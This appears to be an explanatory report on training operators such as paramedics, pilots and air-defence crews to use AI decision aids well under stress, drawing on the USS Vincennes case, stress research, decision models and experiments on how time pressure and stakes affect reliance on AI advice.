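# Training people to make high-risk decisions with AI under stress

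## AI advice in high-risk decisions, and the two ways to misuse it

Commanders, paramedics, pilots and control-room staff sometimes have minutes or seconds to make a decision that lives depend on, and many now make it with advice from artificial intelligence (AI). A decision aid is an AI system that gives a person information, a classification or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. The operator is whoever decides or acts with the aid, from a medic to a general. Training has to teach operators to act on good advice without delay and to catch wrong advice. They have to be able to do both under acute stress, the short, strong bodily and mental response to a situation that a person judges to exceed their ability to cope.

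Three invented cases illustrate these decisions. A paramedic reaches a bus crash with fourteen injured people and two ambulances. A program on her tablet uses each casualty's pulse, breathing rate and responsiveness to assign a priority, and it puts a man who is sitting up and talking in the lowest group. He looks grey to her, but examining him again takes a minute that someone else may need. On a warship, an air-defence crew tracks a radar contact flying straight at the ship from an airfield that both fighters and airliners use. The software marks the contact as hostile, and nobody on board can see the aircraft. Just after take-off, a pilot gets an engine-fire warning and a prompt to shut the engine down, though the engine's other instruments look normal.

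All of these people can do harm by following the aid when it is wrong or overruling it when it is right. They can't be sure at the time whether the aid is right.

### From gathering data to recommending an action

Decision aids differ in how much of the work they take over. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes military systems that gather and analyse data, put it on maps, and help commanders compare courses of action. Air defence has had such systems for decades, and the steps are unusually easy to tell apart in that field.

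*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the stages of a decision with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. Radar first gathers information by finding and tracking an aircraft. The track is then classified as friend, unknown or hostile, either by a sailor or by software following preset rules. The classification is based on the aircraft's position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an "identification friend or foe" query, a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. In a further mode, the software picks out threatening targets and recommends that the crew engage them. Aegis also has a mode in which it is no longer a decision aid, because it fires by itself unless a person stops it.

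The paramedic's tablet goes through the same steps when it reads a pulse, assigns a priority group and proposes whom to load first. What the operator has to check depends on the step. An operator who is shown an altitude has to interpret it, while one who is shown the word "hostile" has to decide whether to believe it, perhaps without seeing the readings behind it. One bad reading at the start may have made every later step wrong.

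Older aids apply fixed rules, so the same input always produces the same output, as with a formula that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. AI systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to follow how they got from input to output. Nadibaidze and her co-authors also warn that words like "support" and "aid" imply that the system helps, which it sometimes doesn't.

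### Trust, reliance and two opposite tendencies

Trust is what a person feels or believes about an aid, while reliance is whether they follow its advice. A person can have either without the other. A pilot who thinks the fire warning is probably false may shut the engine down anyway because the procedure demands it, and a paramedic who thinks highly of her tablet may still overrule its advice about a patient who looks grey. A course that increases people's trust in their aid may therefore not improve their decisions. The goal of training should be appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

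Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two resulting errors. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Their example is the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. In an error of commission, a person acts on incorrect output, as when a Patriot missile crew in Iraq in 2003 confirmed an engagement on a misidentified track.

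Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) argues that someone with a strong automation bias can't also be strongly averse to algorithms, but that someone without the bias isn't necessarily averse and may simply be using the aid well. If that is correct, training can reduce blind following without teaching people to ignore the machine, although no particular course is guaranteed to do so.

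Both terms describe tendencies, which a single mistake doesn't prove. A paramedic who examines the man again, finds nothing and wrongly leaves him at the back of the queue has followed bad advice, but only after checking it.

### Four outcomes, and what the score leaves out

Suppose an operator makes 100 decisions, each with two possible answers, and an AI aid gives advice on every one. The advice is right 90 times. The same arithmetic applies to real tests.

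| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 85 (correct decision) | 5 (wrong decision) | 90 |
| Aid is wrong | 6 (wrong decision) | 4 (correct decision) | 10 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The operator and the aid together, the human-machine team, make 85 + 4 = 89 correct decisions. The aid alone would have made 90. The team makes one fewer because the operator caught four of the aid's errors but rejected five of its correct answers. A team beats its aid only when the operator rejects more wrong advice than right advice.

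This operator scored 89, only one point below 90, but followed 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations. That failure can't be seen from the score because wrong advice makes up only a tenth of the cases. An operator who followed 89 of the right recommendations and all 10 of the wrong ones would also score 89, and would need practice in spotting errors. So would an operator who followed 79 of the right recommendations and none of the wrong ones score 89, but this operator rejected 11 right recommendations and would need to learn how good the aid is. If R is the number of right recommendations followed and W the number of wrong ones followed, the score is R + (10 − W), so every pair with R − W = 79 gives 89. A test that reports only accuracy therefore can't show which kind of training an operator needs.

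The problem gets worse as aids become more accurate. If an aid is right 99 times in 100, an operator who follows it blindly scores 99%, and a hundred-decision test gives only one chance to see whether the operator would notice an error. People may also check a more accurate aid less. Lyell and Coiera (2016), in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that participants made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

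Accuracy also treats all wrong decisions as equal, even though an air-defence crew that follows a false "hostile" may kill a planeload of passengers, while one that rejects a true "hostile" may lose its ship. The table also makes the operator look better than they might with more options, because when there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one automatically gives the right one. A paramedic choosing among four priority groups can reject bad advice and still choose the wrong group.

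To fill in such a table for real people, an experimenter needs to know what they would have decided on their own, because someone who agrees with an aid may have reached the same answer without it. In the 2026 paper, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries and found the cadets better calibrated in their use of the algorithm. They suspect that military training helps explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The test was an online survey with a median length of twelve minutes, taken under conditions very different from those on a ship under attack.

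### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed about 290 people. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony almost second by second and found that they did not match.

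When the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, makes clear that the ship was inside Iranian waters. When one gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew works its displays. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iranian F-14 fighters had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, a military and civilian airfield. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he learned of a possible threat in the air.

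The first mistake was about the aircraft's identity. A crew member selected the airliner on his console and saw, on a separate indicator, a "Mode II" transponder code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. But the indicator only accepted replies from a limited range of distances, which the operator had to move by hand, and he left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the signal. The operator announced an F-14, and another crew member labeled the contact as one on the large screen. A colleague queried the aircraft again and got only "Mode III", the mode that civilian aircraft use, but continued to believe it was an F-14.

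The airliner climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, and the system recorded the climb throughout. But when it was around 15 nautical miles away, the same colleague, whose job was to pass on tactical information, began calling out that it was descending. His own console would have shown him that it was climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had a readout in front of him but did not check it. "I had no reason to doubt them", he testified. Rogers, the captain, was watching the boats on the large screen, which could not display altitude. One officer jumped up and said that this might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

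Kahn and colleagues write in their 2024 brief that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The 2026 paper by Kahn and colleagues goes further and presents the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification. The investigation doesn't support this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever "advertised" Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was following, and that people still had to make that judgement. Aegis had recorded a rising altitude and a Mode III code, but military aircraft can also send Mode III, so the code alone couldn't show that the aircraft was civilian. The crew had no recommendation to reject. They had correct data on their displays but acted on spoken reports that contradicted it. If either tendency fits, automation bias seems closer, because one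 operator treated a single device reading, the stray Mode II signal, as an identification.

It is also uncertain whether correct data would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought a captain with only the system's information "might not have engaged". General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe disagreed with both men's emphasis. He argued that without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", still closing and silent, and the captain would probably have fired anyway.

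Accounts of the false descent differ as well. Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a man convinced that he is watching an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Cox's explanation is that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the wrong aircraft. The 1988 timeline gives this some support. It records an operator calling up track 4474 for five seconds when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, and Vincennes afterwards reported 445 knots for the airliner, which was flying at about 380. But a mixed-up number doesn't easily explain why a man with the right track in front of him repeatedly reported a falling altitude. Both things may have happened. The difference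 matters for training, because stress training might help with distorted perception but would do little about a computer that reuses track numbers.

Any estimate of how much stress contributed is a judgement made after the fact. The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, and the Department of Defense report says only that stress "may have played a major role". There were other weaknesses: an inexperienced officer in a key air-defence seat, an overloaded voice circuit, and the screen that did not show altitude. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away and not in the gunfight, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain thought it was an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with Aegis, had better information. His trust in Aegis may have removed the last check on the Vincennes crew. Even after the engagement, Crowe's first public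 account wrongly described the aircraft as diving and outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports.

Aegis in 1988 was rule-based automation, so any lessons for AI advice are inferences. But Fogarty's recommendations would look familiar to people who now field AI. He recommended design changes, such as an option to show altitude on the large screen and an indicator that follows the selected track. He also wanted missile exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners, so that crews would practise telling airliners from threats. He asked the Navy to study stress in crews with highly sophisticated systems, and a research programme on decisions under stress followed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, now advises commanders to train operators thoroughly in what their AI aids can and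 can't do, and to test those who take part in lethal operations. It is harder to say what training would make appropriate reliance likely under stress, and how far better displays and procedures could replace that training.

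## What stress does to a person's judgement

The Vincennes crew was in a gunfight, with an overloaded voice circuit, less than four minutes to decide and hundreds of lives at stake. These sources of stress can occur separately, and training that helps with one may not help with another.

### Stress and the conditions that resemble it

Acute stress is a person's response to a situation, so the same situation can cause it in one operator and not in another. Four other conditions often accompany it, but each can also occur alone.

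| Condition | What it is | A case without the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Acute stress | A strong response to a situation that seems to exceed one's means of coping | A rested volunteer with nothing to decide holds a hand in ice water while a stranger watches and criticises |
| Time pressure | Less time than the decision would normally take | Friends enjoy a word game against a thirty-second timer |
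| Workload | How much a task demands of attention and memory at once | A trainee controller follows twelve aircraft in an exercise that she can pause whenever she likes |
| Fatigue | Reduced capacity after long effort or too little sleep | A museum guard yawns in an empty gallery at the end of a double shift |
| High stakes | Serious consequences if the decision is wrong | A hospital committee takes a month to choose its next ventilators |

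In an emergency, time pressure and stress tend to occur together and intensify each other. In their review *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) point out that a deadline can cause stress before it arrives, because people see it coming. So an experiment that only gives people less time tests time pressure, and perhaps stress as well, depending on how they react.

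How people respond to stress depends on their appraisal of what the situation demands and what resources they have to meet it. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of American ambulance crews, summarises the theory. People who think their resources are sufficient see a challenge, which can sharpen their attention and movement. If they think their resources fall short, they see a threat, and their working memory, recall and grasp of the whole task tend to suffer. At a bus crash with fourteen injured, a paramedic who has drilled for such scenes may work faster and better than on a normal day, while her partner, two weeks into the job, can't move on from the first bleeding patient.

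Researchers can easily misuse the theory by deciding afterwards that anyone who did badly must have felt threatened. The theory would then fit any result, so it would predict nothing. To avoid this, researchers have to ask people how they see the task before it starts.

### How laboratories cause stress and measure it

In the Trier Social Stress Test, a volunteer does a mock job interview and then mental arithmetic in front of a microphone, a camera, and a man and a woman who show no reaction. The volunteer is told that the two are experts in non-verbal behaviour. The test takes about fifteen minutes, and members of the control group talk for just as long in an empty room. Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, used this test in one experiment and the Maastricht Acute Stress Test in another. In their version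 of the Maastricht test, people do arithmetic on camera with one foot in water at 2 °C, while the control group counts with a foot in lukewarm water.

To check that the stress was real, the team took saliva samples and asked people about their mood. Saliva contains cortisol, a hormone that the adrenal glands release under stress, and amylase, an enzyme that reflects the faster "fight or flight" system. Cortisol rose sharply in the stress groups and their calmness dropped, but amylase rose and fell in much the same way whether or not people had gone through the stressful version. A stressful procedure also doesn't guarantee that a person will be stressed. By the researchers' cut-off for a cortisol response, 12 of 63 people in the stress groups did not respond, and 7 of 65 in the control groups did.

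Some ways of inducing stress can also tire people. Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions*, stressed 20 volunteers by having them add numbers at a fixed pace, and used heart rate and self-reports to confirm that they were stressed. Because fast arithmetic is also hard work, a poorer score afterwards could come partly from tiredness.

### Which effects are well supported

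Among the effects of stress on judgement, the loss of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and update it, has the firmest support. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. Across the 34 that tested working memory, stress lowered performance by 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average stressed person does about as well as someone at the 42nd percentile of unstressed people. This loss is small overall, but it was 0.30 in tasks where people had to remember more and a negligible 0.05 in the others. It also grew with the severity of the stressor, which the researchers rated from 0 to 4. The Trier test scores 3 and an hour as a mock prisoner of war scores 4. Nobody knows how far this trend continues under more severe stress, such as being on a ship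 under fire.

Stress also made people worse at switching between rules, by 0.30 standard deviations. However, only six experiments tested this, and the true effect could be close to zero. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports a short-lived improvement instead.

Stress narrows attention, but Shields and colleagues found that it also makes people worse at ignoring distractions, by 0.21. Their explanation is that people under stress react more to whatever stands out. At the bus crash, that would be the screaming passenger, even though a quiet one may be closer to death.

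The same analysis found stressed people 0.30 better at holding back a movement they were about to make. Dang (2017) objected in a commentary that the analysis had misclassified many tasks as "ignoring distractions" or "holding back", which would undermine both results. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the classification followed earlier research. Even if Shields is right, laboratory tasks of this kind give people a clear signal to stop, which an air-defence crew that ought to hold its fire may not get.

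Many accounts, including the review by Neerincx and colleagues, hold that stress moves people from analysis to habit. That is now in serious doubt, at least for habit in the strict sense of an action that continues after its result has lost its value. Much of the idea comes from two experiments by Schwabe and Wolf (2009, 2010). Volunteers learned which symbols brought them chocolate milk or orange juice, then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Stressed volunteers kept choosing the flavour they had just eaten their fill of. In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments with more people and couldn't reproduce the result. Even their unstressed volunteers didn't distinguish between the two flavours, so there was no goal-directed behaviour for stress to disrupt. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López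 and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers may mistake a deliberate choice for a habit when the reward hasn't lost its appeal.

Zwosta and colleagues tested habits without using food. Their 129 participants spent 784 trials learning to press a particular key for each of eight pictures, then did a task in which the correct key was sometimes the trained one and sometimes the other. The old training caused errors and delays, but no more in stressed people than in calm ones. The data were about five times as likely if stress made no difference as if it did. But results from an hour-old habit may not apply to a drill that a pilot has repeated for twenty years. Stress doesn't seem to make people generally impulsive either. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies, found no consistent change in how strongly people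 prefer money now to more money later.

There is less evidence that stress makes people stick to their first choice. Neerincx and colleagues list this as an effect of stress, but they rely on earlier work and did not test it themselves. The Vincennes crewman who received a civilian code but still believed the aircraft was an F-14 seems to be an example, but calm people also cling to first impressions, so we can't tell from one case whether stress was the cause.

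Neerincx and colleagues describe teams under time pressure that hurry towards agreement and stop comparing alternatives. In an experiment that Hou and colleagues summarise, LeBlanc and colleagues put paramedics through a simulated cardiac emergency. Under high stress, the paramedics communicated worse, remembered less of the case and got lower marks for their overall performance. Their checklist scores alone would not have shown this decline, because they still carried out the well-rehearsed steps.

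### What a faster decision costs

For time pressure, a simple model puts a figure on the loss. Suppose an operator has to choose between "hostile" and "civilian" while evidence trickles in. In the drift-diffusion model, which *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) applies to individuals and groups, the operator keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at zero. On average the total moves towards the correct answer at a speed v, the drift, but random noise of strength s pushes it back and forth. The operator decides when the total reaches +a, the threshold for the correct answer, or −a, the threshold for the wrong one. With a fixed v and s, this gives

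accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016) gives equivalent formulas in a different notation. The second follows from the first. Since the total gains v per unit of time on average, the mean time is the average finishing point divided by v.

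With v = s = 1 and a = 1, the operator is right about 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. If a deadline makes the operator settle for half as much evidence (a = 0.5), accuracy drops to 73% and the average time to 0.23 units. The decision takes less than a third as long, but errors more than double. Doubling the threshold from 1 to 2 instead would raise accuracy to 98% but take 1.93 units, so each further gain in accuracy takes more time than the last.

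People who hurry tend to decide on less evidence and make more mistakes. In *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, 13 volunteers judged moving patterns. They got 98% right in 593 milliseconds when they aimed for accuracy, and 90% right in 498 milliseconds when they aimed for speed. *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* reports that instructions to be fast cut the estimated threshold, the amount of evidence a person needs before deciding, from 0.17 to 0.08. The instructions also changed the drift, the rate at which evidence builds up. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* found a lower threshold in one of its studies than in another, and attributes the difference to time pressure.

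Stress without a deadline may affect judgement differently. In *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues*, people who felt under threat judged whether actions were aggressive just as quickly as people who felt safe. The threat seemed to change where their running total of evidence started, depending on the faces they saw. This effect surprised the researchers, who attribute it partly to the task.

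The difference matters for training. Suppose stress left the threshold at 1 but halved the drift, because the operator took in less from each look at the screen. By the formulas, accuracy would again be 73%, but the decision would take 0.92 units. This operator is already slow, and would need about 3 units to get back to 88% by waiting, four times as long as without stress. Practice in reading the display, or a better display, would help more than advice to slow down. Or suppose an intelligence warning makes an operator start halfway to the "hostile" threshold when the aircraft is civilian. Even though the operator is no less careful, the chance of a false "hostile" rises from 12% to 36% with v, s and a back at 1.

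### Experts who decide at a glance

Yet some people decide both quickly and correctly. Klein, whose research Hou and colleagues compare with their own, found that experienced fire commanders recognised the type of situation they were in and knew the typical response, without comparing any options. Psychologists call this recognition-primed decision-making.

This is consistent with the model if experience raises the drift. An expert with a drift of v = 2 who uses the hurried threshold of 0.5 is right 88% of the time and takes only 0.19 units of time. The analogy is loose because a fire allows more than two responses, but it shows why speed alone doesn't prove carelessness.

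A wrong recognition can feel just like a right one. Fast intuition can be trusted only if the cues mean the same thing as they did in earlier cases and the person found out soon afterwards how those cases ended. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the water is working, but an air-defence officer may serve for twenty years without a real engagement, and can learn from exercises only what their designers included.

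Emergency medicine meets the two conditions in some tasks and not in others. A crew that gives sugar to an unconscious diabetic often sees the patient wake up within minutes, but after taking someone with chest pain to a hospital, the crew may never hear the diagnosis. One person Hou and colleagues interviewed pointed out that the classic signs of a heart attack come from studies of men. A medic who has learned those signs can miss heart attacks in women for years, and experience won't correct the error if nobody reports the misses back. Discussion after a call would help, but whether it happens depends on the crew, and what people learn from it tends not to reach anyone else.

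The paramedic at the bus crash has probably seen many grey-looking patients and watched some of them get worse in her ambulance, so her unease about the talking man is worth taking seriously. But she may never have ranked fourteen casualties for two ambulances before, so she has little experience to base a gut feeling on when she does it.

### What ambulance crews say

Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 emergency clinicians in the United States in June and July 2025. Nine were paramedics and sixteen were emergency medical technicians, who have less training. The twelve technicians at the basic level averaged under two and a half years of experience. The interviews lasted between 22 and 63 minutes and covered how the clinicians work under pressure and what they would want from AI.

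Nine of the 25 rejected the idea that people rise to the occasion in a crisis. One of them said, "I believe that we all fall to the level of our training." Another described getting tunnel vision on high-pressure calls and missing things that would have come out in a relaxed chat about the patient's history. The paper doesn't report how many people described tunnel vision, and these accounts rely on memory because nobody observed the calls.

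The researchers think this is the same mechanism that Klein found in firefighters, but that is doubtful, because the technician they quote in support warned that going off instinct leads to mistakes and said that crews "just go off of protocol". A protocol is a rule written by someone else that a newcomer can follow, whereas recognition comes from a person's own past cases. Both save people from weighing options under stress, but a protocol fails when the patient doesn't fit it, and recognition fails when the person learned from poor feedback.

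If crews do fall back on training, then whatever they should do with an AI's advice has to be part of that training. Judging an unfamiliar suggestion in the middle of a resuscitation would draw on working memory when there is least of it to spare. The crews had their own worries. Nineteen of the 25 doubted that AI would be accurate enough, fifteen expected it to distract them or add to their mental load, and nine feared that people would lean on it too much and lose their skills. (Whether stress really makes people follow advice more is a question for experiments.)

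Hou and colleagues suggest that in the most serious cases an AI system should only collect data and ask nothing of the crew. They also want it to warn crews about things they have overlooked when tunnel vision is likely, which is in those same cases. A spoken reminder of the next protocol step might do both, since the crew wouldn't have to look at a screen or do anything they hadn't practised. But the interviews were about imagined systems, so they can't show whether a medic would hear the reminder during a resuscitation.

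## Whether stress makes people lean more on AI advice

A common argument about AI in emergencies is that stress increases automation bias because it reduces people's capacity to check advice, and people who check less advice follow more of it. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) applies a version of this argument to military targeting and writes that without enough time and context "the human does not challenge the machine".

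The first premise is well supported, at least for time pressure. The second is much less well supported, because someone who can't check advice may instead ignore it, stick with a first guess or run out of time. The two premises also aren't enough to establish the conclusion, because a person who has become worse at a task should follow a good aid more often, and doing so isn't necessarily bias.

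### What a deadline does to checking

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured directly how much people checked. Their 45 volunteers, all novices, looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. A grey cover hid each image except for a small window that people moved with the mouse, so the researchers knew how much of each bag a person had looked at. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. In half of the trials, an aid first marked the bag as safe or dangerous, and it was right 85% of the time.

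Accuracy was 90.4% with a 10-second deadline and 83.7% with a 5-second deadline. The 5-second group uncovered less of the bags without weapons before calling them safe. In bags with weapons, they searched about as much of the image as the 10-second group, but faster, and they missed more weapons. The aid also made people search less of the harmless bags under both deadlines.

For stress without a deadline, the first premise rests mainly on laboratory findings that stress reduces working memory. Those findings make poorer checking plausible, but they are less direct evidence than observing people check an aid.

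### Following more, or only disagreeing more

Rieger and colleagues found no sign in accuracy, speed or the amount searched that the luggage aid had more influence at 5 seconds than at 10, as it should have if less checking led to more following. Their volunteers had little reason to rely on the aid, since they were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it.

The clearest support for the second premise comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). Online volunteers chose medicines for sick aliens by working through a list of logical rules. An AI assistant recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In an experiment with 316 people, some had on-screen timers that suggested a minute per alien, and others had no timers. When the recommendation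 appeared with the puzzle, people without timers gave the same answer as the assistant in 41% of the cases where it was wrong or second-best, and people with timers did so in 59%. When people had to answer before seeing the recommendation and could then revise, the figure rose from 36% without timers to 44% with them, which the researchers call a marginal increase.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant rise. Everyone worked both with and without timers, and people who had the timer first tended to keep working quickly once it was gone. If this also happens outside the laboratory, operators could carry habits from fast drills into decisions they have plenty of time to make.

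In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but people had unlimited time to answer. They first decided alone, then saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system and could change their own. The system was right on 92.3% of the pairs, and the researchers told people this. People changed their answer on 14.8% of pairs after a 10-second look and on 17.7% after a 2-second look.

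This is more reliance in one sense, but Hua and colleagues point to a simple reason for it. People who see a pair only briefly make more mistakes, so they disagree more often with an accurate system and have more occasions to change their minds. The averages in the paper allow a rough check. Unaided accuracy works out at about 68% after 10 seconds and 63% after 2. If people working alone were right on half of the pairs that the system got wrong, they disagreed with it on about 32% of all pairs after 10 seconds and 37% after 2. On the same assumption, they changed their answer in about 46% of those disagreements after 10 seconds and 48% after 2. On this estimate, nearly the whole increase came from having more disagreements, and people were hardly more willing to change their answer in any one of them.

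The experiment leaves it unclear whether people in a hurry accept more of the system's errors. The system's wrong verdicts cut accuracy on those pairs by 44% after the short look and by 31% after the long one. The difference was not significant, but each person saw only two such errors per viewing time, so the experiment may have missed a real difference. An earlier version, with faces that people found easier to match, showed the same general pattern, also without reaching significance.

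### The 30-second limit that "tripled the odds"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a University of Pennsylvania preprint, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They gave people reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and said they could consult a chat assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer on some puzzles and to confidently give the tempting wrong one on others. Of the 485 people in the second experiment, 228 had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no time limit.

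The 30-second limit hurt people's own reasoning. On a puzzle without the assistant, 32.6% of people answered correctly under the limit, compared with 46.9% of those with unlimited time. But people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). They followed its correct answers less often under the limit (67.4% versus 80.3%), perhaps because some of them ran out of time.

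Gupta writes that the limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. The figure comes from the paper's pooled analysis of all three experiments, which gives an odds ratio of 3.19. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 (almost no effect) to 9.88. The ratio also compares following a wrong answer with only one alternative, rejecting it and then solving the puzzle correctly.

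Under the limit, the share of people who correctly rejected the assistant's answer fell by about 12 percentage points to 6.2%. The share who rejected it but gave a different wrong answer rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. The rest followed the assistant, so their share must have risen only from about 76% to 80%. (The 72.3% above is lower, possibly because that count includes unanswered puzzles.) The odds of following the assistant rather than correctly rejecting its answer therefore tripled, from about 4 (76 to 18) to about 13 (80 to 6). Most of that increase came from people who still rejected the assistant's answer but could no longer find the right one.

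For trainers, this is a different problem from operators blindly following the AI. A paramedic who senses that a triage suggestion is wrong still has to work out the right priority in the time she has.

### Stress without a deadline

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, ran the only experiment described here that induced stress and confirmed it with saliva samples. They recruited 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active military duty. Some took the Trier Social Stress Test and others took a harmless version. Cortisol and self-reported anxiety rose only in the first group.

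Everyone then played 100 rounds of a game in which they guessed the next number in a sequence. After each guess, they saw the advice of one of two AI partners and could change their answer. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but the researchers had told people both were right about 90% of the time. The researchers measured reliance as how often people switched to the partner's answer when it differed from their own.

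Stress had no significant effect on reliance overall. People relied more on the better partner whether or not they were stressed. The researchers found an effect only when they looked at the 63 men separately. Stress lowered reliance on the better partner among men who didn't know they would earn 40 cents for each correct answer, but made no difference among those who knew and could watch their earnings. McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that stress kept unmotivated men from noticing how accurate the better partner was.

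If they are right, the second premise can fail in an unexpected way, because people need attention to recognise good advice as well as to catch bad advice. But the evidence is weak. The comparison involves about 30 men, and COVID closures kept the team from reaching its planned sample. The team also examined the men separately only where their results differed from those of the whole group, and differences found this way are often due to chance.

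Stressed people reported more trust in both partners, but their choices did not show that they leaned more on AI. A questionnaire alone might have led the researchers to conclude that stress makes people lean on AI.

### When more depends on the answer

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that high stakes made people more likely to accept bad advice from an AI system. He had expected high stakes to protect people by making them more careful. His 52 online volunteers diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 cases alone, then again with an AI system that was right on 28 of them. The low-stakes group stood to lose a £1.50 bonus for poor accuracy and read that the disease was mild. The high-stakes group stood to lose £4.50, had to meet a stricter standard and read that the disease was life-threatening.

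The second group took longer over its decisions with the AI but made more mistakes on the 12 cases that the AI got wrong, so spending more time on a case doesn't necessarily mean checking it well. The higher stakes may not have felt higher, since both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5. Their trust in the AI was also similar.

In Johnson's estimates, extra deliberation helped people resist wrong advice at low stakes but made almost no difference at high stakes. At low stakes, each standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds that someone who had been right would resist wrong advice (an odds ratio of 3.09). At high stakes, this ratio has to be multiplied by 0.32, which gives almost exactly 1. Johnson also reports that people under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but these estimates don't support that claim.

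Money had a better effect in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its correct ones. Because the same people got both the reward and the feedback, the effects of the two can't be separated. Johnson's volunteers also had money at stake, but he describes showing them the correct diagnoses only during practice, so feedback may explain the difference. Air-defence crews and paramedics usually get little feedback during an emergency, even though the stakes are high.

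### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Source of pressure | How often the aid was right | When people saw the advice | What happened to reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 seconds per bag instead of 10 | 85% | Before the image | No sign of an increase |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Timers suggesting a minute per puzzle | 60%, and second-best in another 20% | With the puzzle, or after their own answer | Clear increase when advice came with the puzzle, marginal increase when it came later |
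| Hua and colleagues | A 2-second look instead of 10 | 92.3% | After their own answer | More changed answers, no significant rise in accepted errors |
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment | 30 seconds per puzzle | About half the time | When they asked for it | Wrong advice followed about as often |
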